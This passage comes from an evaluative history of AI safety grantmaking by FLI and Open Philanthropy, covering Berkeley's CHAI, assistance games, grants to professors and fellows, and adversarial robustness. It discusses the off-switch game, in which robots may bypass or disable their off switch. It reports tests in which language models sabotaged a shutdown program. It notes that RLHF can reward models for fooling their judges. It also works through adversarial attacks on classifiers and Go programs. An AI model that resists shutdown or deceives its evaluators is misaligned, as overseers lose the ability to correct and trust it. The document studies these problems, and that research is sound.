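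Developers now mostly teach language models what people want through reinforcement learning from human feedback, so this research has had little direct use. Evans stayed in the field and became one of its leading experimenters. In 2025 he and his colleagues showed that training a language model to write insecure code could also make it give hostile answers to unrelated questions. FLI supported him early, but FHI employed him and deserves part of the credit.

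Dietterich was already president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society. A program trained to recognise ten species of insect will usually assign an eleventh to one of the ten. Dietterich wanted such a program to recognise that the insect was unfamiliar and ask for help. In 2018 he and his colleagues published a method that gives each image a score for strangeness and then works out how many unfamiliar insects a given cut-off would catch. Suppose that 10% of new images show unknown species. If 5% of the known species score above the cut-off, and 13.5% of all the new images do, the share of unknown species above it must be

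(0.135 − 0.9 × 0.05) / 0.1 = 0.9.

The cut-off therefore catches 90% of the unknown insects without anyone having to label any of them, but the method requires a good estimate of how common the unknown species are. This is useful work on a real safety problem, but Dietterich had studied anomaly detection before 2015 and would probably have continued without FLI.

Ermon is now best known for a method for generating images that he and Yang Song published in 2019, which became one of the foundations of modern image generators. He later co-founded a company that applies related ideas to language models. This is mostly capabilities work. He also co-wrote a 2023 paper on a simpler way to train language models on people's preferences, which many developers have used. Neither the capabilities work nor the paper follows closely from his 2015 proposal. FLI chose both Ermon and Evans again in 2018,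 when it gave about $2 million to ten teams.

Fallenstein's grant supported the agent foundations research at MIRI described earlier. Herd's project had the least visible effect. He and his colleagues published a few papers on how a brain-like system's goals might change as it learned, but AI companies built their systems differently, and the papers seem to have had little influence on those companies. Herd later left neuroscience to work full-time on alignment.

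Evans, Fallenstein and Grace already belonged to the small AI safety community in 2015. The other three came from outside it, so they are a better test of whether FLI could draw new people in. Of those three, only Herd made safety his main subject. Three people are too small a sample to be conclusive, but their careers somewhat support Open Philanthropy's worry about researchers who continue their previous work.

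### The National Science Foundation and DARPA

FLI made much larger claims for the programme, writing in its annual report that it had helped "the beneficial AI movement go mainstream" and that many other groups had taken up the subject because of the conference, the letters and the grants. Its first example was a workshop on AI and ethics at the conference of Dietterich's association. However, Conn (2015), in FLI's own review of the year, dated that conference to January. FLI did not announce the grants until July, and the workshop's organisers must have planned it before the Puerto Rico conference.

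GiveWell described the competition as the first set of grants explicitly aimed at mainstream academic work on AI safety. Tegmark was less exact when he told Carrier Management (2015) that all earlier investments had gone into making AI more intelligent, since donors had supported MIRI and FHI for years. Open Philanthropy also learned to treat FLI's descriptions with some care after it found significantly fewer very strong proposals in the first round than FLI's summary of the reviewers' opinions had led it to expect.

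Hector Munoz-Avila, a programme director at the NSF, contacted Stuart Russell partly because of the open letter. Russell then argued for adding language like FLI's to an NSF call for research on systems that monitor and assess themselves. Open Philanthropy did not know whether the grant competition contributed to this. In 2023 the NSF launched a programme on the safety of learning systems, but Open Philanthropy helped fund it directly, which explains the launch more simply than the events of 2015 do.

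The link to DARPA is weaker. Open Philanthropy suggested, without specific evidence, that DARPA's programme on "explainable" AI, which aimed to help people understand a system's decisions, might be related to the interest in the competition. DARPA's staff later wrote that they had formulated the programme in 2015, so the timing fits. But DARPA could easily have seen without FLI that soldiers and intelligence analysts need to know when to trust a machine's advice.

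The NSF episode is therefore the best evidence that FLI influenced a public funder. That influence came from the letter, and it is unclear whether the grants contributed. FLI spent about 5% of its 2015 budget of $2.9 million on conferences, mainly the one in Puerto Rico, so the meeting that produced the letter cost Tallinn at most about $145,000, about as much as an average research project in the competition.

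## Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI

In August 2016, Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley, $5,555,550 over five years so that Stuart Russell could launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). This was about sixteen times what Russell had won in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, where his project grant was the largest. Russell had co-written *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook, so he already had the standing among computer scientists that MIRI and FHI lacked.

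### What Open Philanthropy expected

Open Philanthropy considered Russell more focused on the dangers of advanced AI than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority. It expected the centre to help newcomers learn about AI safety and perhaps build careers in it. It also hoped a well-funded centre at a major university would make the subject a normal part of machine learning. It listed research topics only as ones the centre "may focus on", so the careers of Russell's students are a fairer test of the grant than any particular discovery.

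Russell thought the centre could spend $1.5–2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. The grant supplied $1.1 million a year. He also had about $280,000 from DARPA, $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, and his Future of Life Institute grant, but he had already committed most of that money or soon would. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre without substantial new funding, and it knew of nobody else likely to provide it soon. He had applied to the National Science Foundation for another $7–10 million, but competition for those grants was fierce, so Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result.

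The centre therefore probably opened in 2016 because of the grant, though Russell might have opened one later with government money. He and his colleagues had already published the centre's main idea that June, so the grant did not lead to it.

Open Philanthropy continued to fund the center. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records a small supplement, and its *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a renewal worth more than twice the original grant. Other money went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that helps university researchers with hiring and purchases. The amounts come from Good Ventures and from two Longterm Wiki pages that reproduce the funder's descriptions, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)* and *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI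 Internships*.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years | Launch of the centre |
| November 2019 | Berkeley | $200,000 over two years | Research by students and postdocs |
| November 2019 | BERI | $705,000 over two years | Support for the centre, and machine learning researchers |
| January 2021 | Berkeley | $11,955,246 over five years | More research and student training |
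| After 2019 | BERI | $1,126,160 | A computer cluster and someone to manage it |
| After February 2022 | BERI | $1,050,000 over two years | Stipends, software and computing for interns |

These grants total $20.6 million, almost exactly what Open Philanthropy gave FHI. Two earlier grants to BERI would raise the total slightly. BERI could buy computers and pay interns without going through the university. FHI received this kind of help only after Oxford had frozen its hiring. BERI's help probably spared Russell some of Bostrom's difficulties.

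### Assistance games

Programmers usually give a machine a fixed goal, and the machine pursues it even if the programmers have left something out of it. Russell wanted machines to account for uncertainty about what people want. With Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, he described such a machine as one player in a game. They first called the game *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, and researchers now usually call it an *assistance game*.

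The game has two players, a person and a machine. At each step t the world is in some state s, the person takes an action h and the machine takes an action m. Both players then receive the same reward, which depends on a description θ of what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The machine tries to make the expected total of these shared rewards as large as possible:

E[R(s₁, h₁, m₁; θ) + γR(s₂, h₂, m₂; θ) + γ²R(s₃, h₃, m₃; θ) + …],

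where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Because the machine can't see θ, it has to learn from what the person does. Suppose a kitchen robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want tea or coffee. People who want tea take out the teapot 90% of the time, and people who want coffee do so 10% of the time. If the owner takes out the teapot, the probability that she wants tea rises to

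(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The robot can then boil the water or, if a mistake would be serious, ask its owner first. She knows the robot is watching, so she also has a reason to make her wishes obvious. The programs Owain Evans worked on differ mainly in that they learn from behaviour that nobody intended as a lesson.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) acknowledged that Alan Fern and others had already published a similar model in 2014. Russell's group treated the person as a player with a strategy and applied the model to the control of powerful machines.

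### The off-switch game

Some sceptics had argued that a machine would not resist being switched off unless somebody programmed it to value its own survival. Russell answered that a robot told to fetch the coffee would have a reason to resist, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is switched off. This matches Bostrom's argument about instrumental convergence.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduced the dispute to a single decision by a robot that has a plan. The robot can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the person in charge. It can announce the plan and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth nothing to anyone.

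Suppose the robot is tidying a study and plans to throw away a box of old papers. It thinks there is a 70% chance that they are rubbish, in which case clearing them out is worth 10 points to the owner. There is a 30% chance that she treasures them, and then losing them would cost her 20 points. The robot's options are worth:

Act at once: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1 point.

Wait: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 points.

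Switch itself off: 0 points.

Waiting is the robot's best choice because its owner will stop it only if the plan is bad for her. The robot's goal is whatever she wants, so it has no reason to disable the switch, and it gains 6 points by leaving the switch alone.

Now suppose the robot is certain that the papers are rubbish. Acting at once is worth 10 points. Waiting is also worth 10 if the owner never makes mistakes, so the two options are equally good. But if she wrongly stops the robot one time in ten, waiting is worth only 9 points, so the robot will bypass her, even if it is wrong about the papers.

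An uncertain robot can do better by waiting for its owner's decision even if she sometimes makes mistakes. Let p be the probability the robot gives to the papers being rubbish, and suppose she makes the wrong choice 10% of the time in either direction. Acting at once is worth 30p − 20 points and waiting is worth 11p − 2, so waiting is better when p is below 18/19, or about 95%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave an example in which the machine should be this confident: a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

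"The Off-Switch Game" proved that if a person always chooses correctly, a robot never loses by waiting for her to approve its plan or switch it off, and gains whenever it thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad for her. This improved on an earlier proposal by MIRI researchers and Stuart Armstrong, which could at best make a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. But designers can't simply make a robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what its owner wants can't propose a useful plan, and the loss grows with the number of plans it can choose from.

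The paper's acknowledgments list Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, the National Science Foundation and Berkeley's Deep Drive Center, so even this result had several funders.

### Objections to the idea

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged an important limit, which is that the robot in their game can learn about the owner's wishes only by letting her decide. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, study her diaries until it was 96% sure about the papers, and then throw the papers away. Critics around MIRI call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Once the machine has learned everything it thinks people can teach it, it has no more reason to obey them.

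That would be harmless if the machine had learned correctly. But its programmers have to choose which goals it considers possible and how it interprets people's behaviour. If they don't allow for someone treasuring old papers, the robot won't learn from the owner's protests that she does, and will conclude that she is making a mistake. Ryan Carey made this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), which showed that such errors can remove a machine's reason to obey a shutdown command.

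Later papers questioned the original game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argued that its assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the person's mistakes were usually unrealistic, and worked out what the robot would do under any others. The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), which Russell co-wrote, dropped that assumption and found that the robot may avoid the switch even if the person is perfectly rational. For example, a robot about to throw out a box that looks precious may have seen that it holds only junk mail. If the robot can't tell the owner what it saw, she would stop it, so it serves her better by going ahead.

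These objections don't refute Russell's main point, since a machine that is certain of the wrong goal is worse than one that is uncertain about its goal. But they show that the uncertainty must be of the right kind. Designers still need a good model of what people want and how people make mistakes, and the lack of one was much of the original problem.

The danger is no longer purely theoretical. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported that in tests some of OpenAI's language models had sabotaged a shutdown program so they could finish a set of maths problems. OpenAI had not trained those models with assistance games, so the tests provide little evidence about whether Russell's solution would work.

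### An assistant in Minecraft

No leading developer is known to train its main models by solving an assistance game. Developers mostly rely on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Laidlaw and colleagues, all at Berkeley, argued that this method rewards a model for fooling the people who judge its answers. It also gives the model little reason to ask what someone meant, because people usually score one reply at a time.

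They gave two reasons why assistance games had remained little used. The machine has to plan while considering a huge number of possible goals, which takes too much computation, and it needs a realistic model of how people behave. Earlier experiments had avoided both difficulties by using tiny worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals.

The Berkeley team built a harder test in a simple version of the video game Minecraft. A person sees a plan of a house and builds it from blocks. The assistant can also place and break blocks, but it has to guess the design from more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. The team first tried a standard learning method, which rewarded the assistant for correct blocks and penalised it for wrong ones. The assistant's early guesses were mostly wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

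The team's own program, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. It then uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of moves, much as DeepMind's chess and Go program AlphaZero does. The team trained AssistanceZero with a simulated builder based on 18 recorded sessions with five people.

| Assistant | Actions by the simulated builder | Share of the house built by the assistant | Helpfulness rating from real people (out of 5) |
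|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Trained to imitate a human expert | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated builder about a quarter of the work. It also learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

This is the best evidence so far that assistance games can work beyond toy problems. But the team did not compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, because that method did not suit the game. A computer can also check every block of a house against a definite plan, while most things people want from a language model have no such plan. Laidlaw and colleagues only sketched how to train a language model with assistance games, using one model to play the person and another to judge the result. Nearly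 nine years after the first paper, the centre's main idea was still at an early stage.

### Robots and Go programs that lose to nonsense

Some of the centre's other research applies more directly to the systems that companies build. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), the doctoral student Adam Gleave and his colleagues studied simulated robots that had learned to compete by playing against each other. In one game, a runner tries to reach a line while a blocker tries to stop it. Gleave's team left the runner unchanged and trained a new blocker to beat it, using less than 3% as much training as the runner had received.

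The new blocker lay on the ground in strange positions and never stood up, yet it won 86% of the games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. It won by confusing the runner rather than getting in its way. When the team prevented the runner from seeing its opponent, the runner almost always won.

Gleave and others later used the same approach against KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games, and an amateur player who studied its strategy beat a similar Go program 14 times out of 15. Russell wrote in *Progress Report* (2023) that no human would fall for the strategy. A system can therefore perform far better than people on average and still have weaknesses that an opponent can find. This matters to anyone who relies on such a system for security, whether or not assistance games succeed.

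### Where the students went

CHAI's *Our People* page lists 15 former doctoral students and their later jobs, though a few entries are out of date.

| Later work | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety nonprofits | 5 | Adam Gleave and Vael Gates (FAR.AI), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Lawrence Chan (METR), Daniel Filan (MATS) |
| Large AI developers | 5 | Rohin Shah and Michael Dennis (Google DeepMind), Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins (OpenAI), Smitha Milli (Meta) |
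| University faculty | 3 | Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Jaime Fernández Fisac (Princeton), Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford) |
| Other companies | 2 | Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI), Thanard Kurutach (Cruise) |

The five graduates in the first row all joined or founded organisations that work on AI safety, with Gleave and Hendrycks founding theirs. Shah and Toyer joined safety teams at large developers, so at least seven of the 15 went to safety organisations or teams. Hadfield-Menell also continued his alignment research at MIT. The list omits at least one other graduate, Andrea Bajcsy, who became a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

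This record is much better than that of the three outsiders in the previous section's sample, only one of whom made safety his main subject. But students who apply to a centre for AI safety are often already interested in the subject, and some would have found another way into it. Also, five of the 15 had begun their doctorates before the centre opened. Sadigh finished hers less than a year after the first grant, so the centre deserves very little credit for her career.

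Shah is the best example of what Open Philanthropy hoped for. He began his doctorate in 2014 on programs that write other programs, became convinced that AI safety mattered more, and joined the centre in his fourth year. According to CHAI (2020), he started the Alignment Newsletter while there, summarising new research for the field. Without the centre, he would have had far fewer people at Berkeley to work with when he switched to safety.

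The centre's internships also brought people into the field, at a lower cost. Beth Barnes, one of the first interns in 2017, later founded METR, which tests how dangerous new AI models might be. At least four former interns returned to the centre as doctoral students. But an internship lasts only a few months, so it deserves a small share of the credit for anyone's later career.

Some of the centre's work would probably have happened anyway under a different label. Several of its professors already studied robotics or machine learning in general, and its 2022–23 publication list includes a paper on diagnosing hepatitis B. Open Philanthropy's worry about relabelled research applies here too, though less strongly than to the 2015 competition.

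### Russell's public role

Russell presented assistance games to general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019). Open Philanthropy paid a publicity firm $17,000 to help promote the book, a small sum compared with its other grants. In 2021 he gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, a well-known annual radio series. Since 2022 he has also directed Berkeley's Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public.

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 greatly increased demand for Stuart Russell's views. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and he defended it on CNN and in many other interviews. That July he testified to a committee of the US Senate. He later helped set up the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025.

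In the first half of 2023 alone, Russell listed meetings at 10 Downing Street, the US State Department and the French finance ministry, and several calls with people negotiating the EU's AI Act.

His influence on their decisions is harder to establish, and the centre has sometimes overstated it. *Progress Report* named Charles Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, among the politicians Russell had engaged with, but its list of meetings mentions only Schumer's staff. It also called Russell "instrumental" in classifying recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media, as high-risk under the AI Act. The European Parliament added the largest platforms' recommender systems to its draft in 2023, but the final law, which the EU adopted a year later, left them out.

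Russell's textbook and his position at Berkeley would have made him a prominent voice on AI even without Open Philanthropy. Its grants gave him staff, colleagues and a research programme to cite when journalists asked what people should do about the danger from AI. That probably made him more effective, but most of the credit for his public work belongs to him.

### The centre in 2026

The centre was still open in September 2026, with Mark Nitzberg as executive director. CHAI listed about 20 current doctoral students, though some had probably graduated. The newest had started in autumn 2025. Russell still supervised many of the students. Dragan, whose own grant and later post are covered in the next section, was still listed as faculty.

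The centre's funding is less certain. Open Philanthropy intended its 2021 renewal to last five years, so the money was due to run out around the start of 2026. The grant provided around $2.4 million a year, a third of what Russell had once hoped to spend. The centre also has gifts from other donors, and Berkeley pays its professors in any case, so it could continue on a smaller scale without another large grant, but keeping its postdocs, interns and computers would be harder.

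Open Philanthropy hoped that AI safety would become an ordinary part of AI research, and at Berkeley it largely has. The centre belongs to the university's main AI laboratory, Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research (BAIR), which listed AI safety alongside robotics and computer vision among the subjects of its 2026 doctoral graduates (BAIR, 2026). The success of language models would probably have made the subject respectable by then anyway. But the centre's students who finished before ChatGPT appeared had trained when few other universities offered a doctorate in AI safety, and several were already running organisations or research teams when demand for people with that training suddenly grew.

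## Direct grants to machine learning professors and students

In 2017 and 2018 Open Philanthropy gave about $6.4 million to nine established university researchers, most of them well known for other work in machine learning. It wanted them to spend part of their time on AI safety. It later added fellowships for doctoral students and a series of grants for research on *adversarial robustness*, a system's ability to withstand inputs designed to fool it.

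### Why fund famous professors?

Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* lists three goals for such grants: a pipeline of younger researchers, progress on technical problems, and a more firmly established field. The plan relied on professors' academic status. Doctoral students usually work on problems their supervisor takes seriously, so a respected professor who took up safety could train students in it and make the subject seem normal to colleagues.

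The choice of person mattered more than the choice of project. Liang received $1,337,600 over four years to fund about 20% of his research time and about three students. He proposed to choose among four topics, including robustness and programs that estimate their own uncertainty. Open Philanthropy let him change direction as he learned more. Two of its advisors recommended the grant, though they disagreed with him and each other about parts of the plan. Liang had once convinced Daniel Dewey of the value of a line of research that Dewey had doubted.

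One weakness of the plan is that famous professors rarely lack money. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) acknowledged that Yoshua Bengio's institute, now called Mila, was already fairly well funded. Bengio thought he could use only $400,000 a year for safety research, and Open Philanthropy gave him the full amount. Only eight months earlier, Google had announced $3.36 million for his team, according to *Google Is Stepping Up Its Giving for Artificial Intelligence* (2016). A grant to such a group can change what its members work on, but it probably won't increase the total amount of research by much. Like the 2015 competition, these grants are best judged by whether the recipients changed what they worked on.

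### What the nine did next

The amounts below come from the grant pages for Liang and Montreal, Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*, Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)*, and Open Philanthropy's description of its gift to Dan Boneh. The later positions listed are as of 2024 to 2026, and some people may have moved since.

| Researcher | Grant | Subject of the grant | Later work | Mainly |
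|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percy Liang, Stanford | $1,337,600 | Reliable machine learning | Stanford; co-founder of Together AI | Both |
| Yoshua Bengio, Montreal | $1,600,000 | His choice of safety research | LawZero; International AI Safety Report | Safety |
| Joelle Pineau, McGill | $800,000, shared with Precup | Bengio's safety agenda | Chief AI officer of Cohere, after leading research at Meta | Capabilities |
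| Doina Precup, McGill | See Pineau | Bengio's safety agenda | McGill and Google DeepMind | Capabilities |
| Sergey Levine, Berkeley | $1,450,016, shared with Dragan | Robots with badly specified goals | Berkeley; co-founder of Physical Intelligence, a robotics company | Capabilities |
| Anca Dragan, Berkeley | See Levine | Robots with badly specified goals | Head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind | Safety |
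| Pieter Abbeel, Berkeley | $1,145,000, shared with Tamar | Robust and interpretable models | Amazon's research on advanced AI models | Capabilities |
| Aviv Tamar, Berkeley | See Abbeel | Robust and interpretable models | Robot learning at the Technion in Israel | Capabilities |
| Dan Boneh, Stanford | $100,000, shared with a student | Security of machine learning | Cryptography and computer security at Stanford | Neither |

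By this rough count, two of the nine now work mainly on safety, five work mainly on capabilities, Liang works on both and Boneh works on neither. The five were already mostly capabilities researchers when Open Philanthropy chose them, and the grants don't seem to have moved them to safety work for long.

The grant contributed little to Dragan's success, because she had co-written the first paper on assistance games in 2016. It did support a collaboration with Levine that fitted its purpose well. In 2019 she and Levine, their student Siddharth Reddy and two researchers at DeepMind published a method for a robot to learn what someone wants before it acts. The program generates examples of possible behaviour, including dangerous behaviour, and the person judges them. A simulated racing car can then learn that its user dislikes crashes without crashing. Levine later concentrated on making robots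 more capable.

Liang's record best matches the original theory. In 2018 he and his students Aditi Raghunathan and Jacob Steinhardt published one of the first methods for proving that an image classifier would resist attack. For one small network that reads handwritten digits, they proved that changing each pixel's brightness by up to 10% could not push the error rate above 35%. Open Philanthropy renewed his support with $1.5 million over three years. It then gave $250,000 towards HELM, his public system for testing language models, according to Longterm Wiki.

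Both students became professors who work on safety, and Open Philanthropy has since funded Raghunathan's group at Carnegie Mellon. But Steinhardt was already advising Open Philanthropy in 2016, so the grant did not introduce him to the subject. Liang's company, Together AI, sells computing power to people who train and run AI models, which is capabilities work.

The smallest grant, Boneh's $100,000, may have been the best value. He shared it with his doctoral student Florian Tramèr. Open Philanthropy already considered Tramèr very strong and described the gift as "a small nudge" towards machine learning security. Tramèr is now a professor at ETH Zurich and a leading researcher on attacks against AI systems.

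### Why did Bengio change his mind?

Bengio has become one of the most influential people in AI safety. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, which gives governments a summary of research on AI risks. He also leads LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build what he calls "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts events but has no goals of its own. Such a system could estimate how likely another AI's plan is to cause harm, and block the plan if the risk is too high. Fortune (2026) reported that he is now "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals. The 2017 grant was very worthwhile if it led to even a small part of this work.

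The grant came before Bengio's public warnings, and Open Philanthropy had predicted that he would be a valuable member of the safety community. But he was already interested when it approached him. In *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, an online discussion of the award, one commenter recalled that Bengio had been dismissive three years earlier and credited a Future of Life Institute conference with changing his mind. Another said that David Krueger, a student at MILA, ran safety meetups there and had played a significant role.

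Krueger's influence took a long time to show. In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, Bengio said he had supervised Krueger's master's degree but had not paid much attention to his worries. Bengio had thought dangerous AI was too far away for anyone to do much about it.

Bengio gave a fuller account in 2023 in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. In 2019, he had read a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and understood the argument, but he still believed that AI research was on a good course. He kept working on deliberate reasoning, or what he calls "system 2" abilities. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he first looked for its mistakes. Within a month or two its command of language had impressed him, and GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning.

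He had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, but now thought it was 5 to 20 years away, with 90% confidence. He signed the open letter that called for a pause, read more about safety, and concluded that nobody knew how to make a powerful AI agent controllable. He does not mention the 2017 grant in the essay.

In interviews with TIME, WNYC Studios and the World Economic Forum's Pomeroy and Whiting (2026), he also dates the change to his encounter with ChatGPT. These accounts all rely on his memory, though, and people don't always know what has influenced them, so his behaviour is better evidence. During the grant, which ran for four years from 2017, he kept trying to make AI more capable. He also says he began to read more about safety only in 2023, which suggests that the grant had not led him to study it deeply.

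Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio, began to warn about extinction in the same spring without any comparable grant. Pineau and Precup shared in the Montreal grant but did not become prominent voices on catastrophic risk. These comparisons with Bengio suggest that ChatGPT mattered much more than the money.

Open Philanthropy can still claim a little credit. Its grant may have helped students such as Krueger discuss safety at the institute. When Bengio became worried, he had people nearby who had thought about the problem for years, and he thanked Krueger and more than a dozen others at the end of his essay. This influence is plausible but hard to measure, and Krueger had started before the grant.

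It is also unclear how Open Philanthropy judged the research itself. In 2017 it said it would probably renew the grant in 2020 if the work went well and the two sides came to understand each other better. It lists no renewal under the institute's old name, though Bengio may not have asked for one. Open Philanthropy later gave the institute, by then renamed Mila, $2 million over two years for safety research, and was among LawZero's first donors. Those later gifts contributed more to his current work than the 2017 grant did.

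### The AI Fellowship

Students are easier to influence than famous professors because they have not yet settled on a subject. In 2018 Open Philanthropy began to fund doctoral students directly. It chose seven people from more than 180 applicants and expected to spend about $1,245,000 on them over five years (*Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*). It added eight people in 2019, for about $2,325,000 (*Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*). Open Philanthropy lists five classes up to 2022, which cost $8.7 million in total.

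Applicants had to show an interest in making AI's long-term effects a central focus of their research, but fellows could decide which work would help. Open Philanthropy gave them a reading list centred on alignment and told them to expect very different lines of research. It applied this very broadly in some of its early choices. Noam Brown had already built the first program to beat top professionals at no-limit poker, and Aidan Gomez was looking for ways to scale neural networks "towards trillions of parameters".

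The table sorts the first 15 fellows by the work they have become known for. The boundaries are debatable, since a method that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful too.

| Main work | Number | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness, interpretability or human preferences | 5 | Aditi Raghunathan, Ruth Fong, Andrew Ilyas, Julius Adebayo, Smitha Milli |
| More capable AI systems | 5 | Noam Brown (reasoning models at OpenAI), Aidan Gomez (chief executive of Cohere), Michael Janner (planning), Siddharth Karamcheti and Max Simchowitz (robot learning) |
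| Other subjects | 5 | Chris Maddison (general machine learning), Felix Berkenkamp (industrial uses of AI), Jon Gauthier (language and the brain), Pratyusha Kalluri and Lydia Liu (social effects of AI) |

So a third of them do safety work under a generous definition, one that includes, for example, interpretability, the study of how a network reaches its answers, which is useful for many reasons besides preventing catastrophe. Brown and Gomez, the two best-known people on the list, both work on capabilities. Gomez's company, which builds language models for businesses, now employs Pineau.

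The next two classes did much better at producing safety researchers. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class* named ten fellows from more than 380 applicants, about twice as many as the year before. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* profiled five more, although its summary counts four. At least eight of these 15 went on to work on safety, including Ethan Perez, Collin Burns and Jesse Mu, who all joined Anthropic. Another fellow, Dan Hendrycks, worked on safety through his Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Hinton and Bengio were its first signatories.

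The later fellows may have chosen safety more often because the field had grown, or because Open Philanthropy had become better at picking people who already cared about it. In the second case, the fellowship itself may have changed little. Hendrycks, for example, had developed ImageNet-C with Thomas Dietterich in 2019, a year before his award. It tests whether a program can still recognise photographs after effects such as blur and snow are added. He had already chosen his subject, so the money mainly gave him more freedom to pursue it.

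Hendrycks and Milli also appear in the previous section's list of Berkeley graduates. Open Philanthropy supported both of them through the fellowship and through Berkeley's centre, so anyone adding up the successes of its grants should count each of them only once.

At Berkeley, Steinhardt advised three of the fellows in the 2020 and 2021 classes, including Hendrycks. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* records $1,111,000 over three years for his students there. In 2019 he was a new professor, much less famous than Bengio, but he had worked on safety for years. His example suggests that young academics who already cared about safety were a better choice for training students than famous ones who might come to care about it.

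### How to fool an image classifier

Open Philanthropy's later grants to professors focused mainly on adversarial robustness. To see the basic problem, suppose a very simple program decides whether a picture shows a stop sign. The picture has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The program multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "stop sign" if the total is above zero. Half of the weights are 0.01 and half are −0.01. One picture of a stop sign scores 0.5, so the program gets it right.

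An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. A person would hardly notice. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so the new total is

0.5 − 10,000 × 0.0001 = −0.5.

The program now fails to recognise the sign. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. A program can therefore cope with ordinary noise in tests and still fail when an attacker chooses the noise. Large neural networks have the same weakness, although their calculations are far more complicated.

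In 2017 Aleksander Madry of MIT and his colleagues described what became the standard defence, *adversarial training*. Let L measure how wrong a network with weights w is about a picture x whose correct label is y. Let δ be the attacker's change, which may alter no pixel by more than ε. The developer looks for the weights that

minimise the average over all pictures of [the largest L(w, x + δ, y) for any allowed δ].

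The developer repeatedly attacks each training picture, altering it to fool the network, and teaches the network the right answer for the altered version. On a standard set of small photographs, Madry's best network recognised about 87% of unaltered pictures and 46% of attacked ones. An ordinary network recognises about 95% of unaltered pictures and almost no attacked ones. By 2024, after seven years of work, the best result against attacks of this size had risen to about 74%, so the problem was still far from solved.

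### The robustness grants and language models

Around 2021 Open Philanthropy gave Madry's group $1.43 million over three years to study robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". It gave Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon $330,000 for the same purpose, and Good Ventures reports $730,000 for Ludwig Schmidt at the University of Washington. Open Philanthropy also lists smaller grants to David Wagner at Berkeley and Dimitris Tsipras at Stanford, and Longterm Wiki lists two more, to Shibani Santurkar at Stanford and Robin Jia at the University of Southern California.

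These seven grants total $3.8 million. About three-quarters of the money went to Madry, two of his former students and Schmidt, who had co-written the 2017 paper with him. The grants focused on one already popular subject with thousands of published papers, so they probably changed the field less than the same sum would have a few years earlier.

The bet had a reasonable argument behind it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) listed robustness as one of four main problems for the field. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is of limited use if an attacker can easily get around the training.

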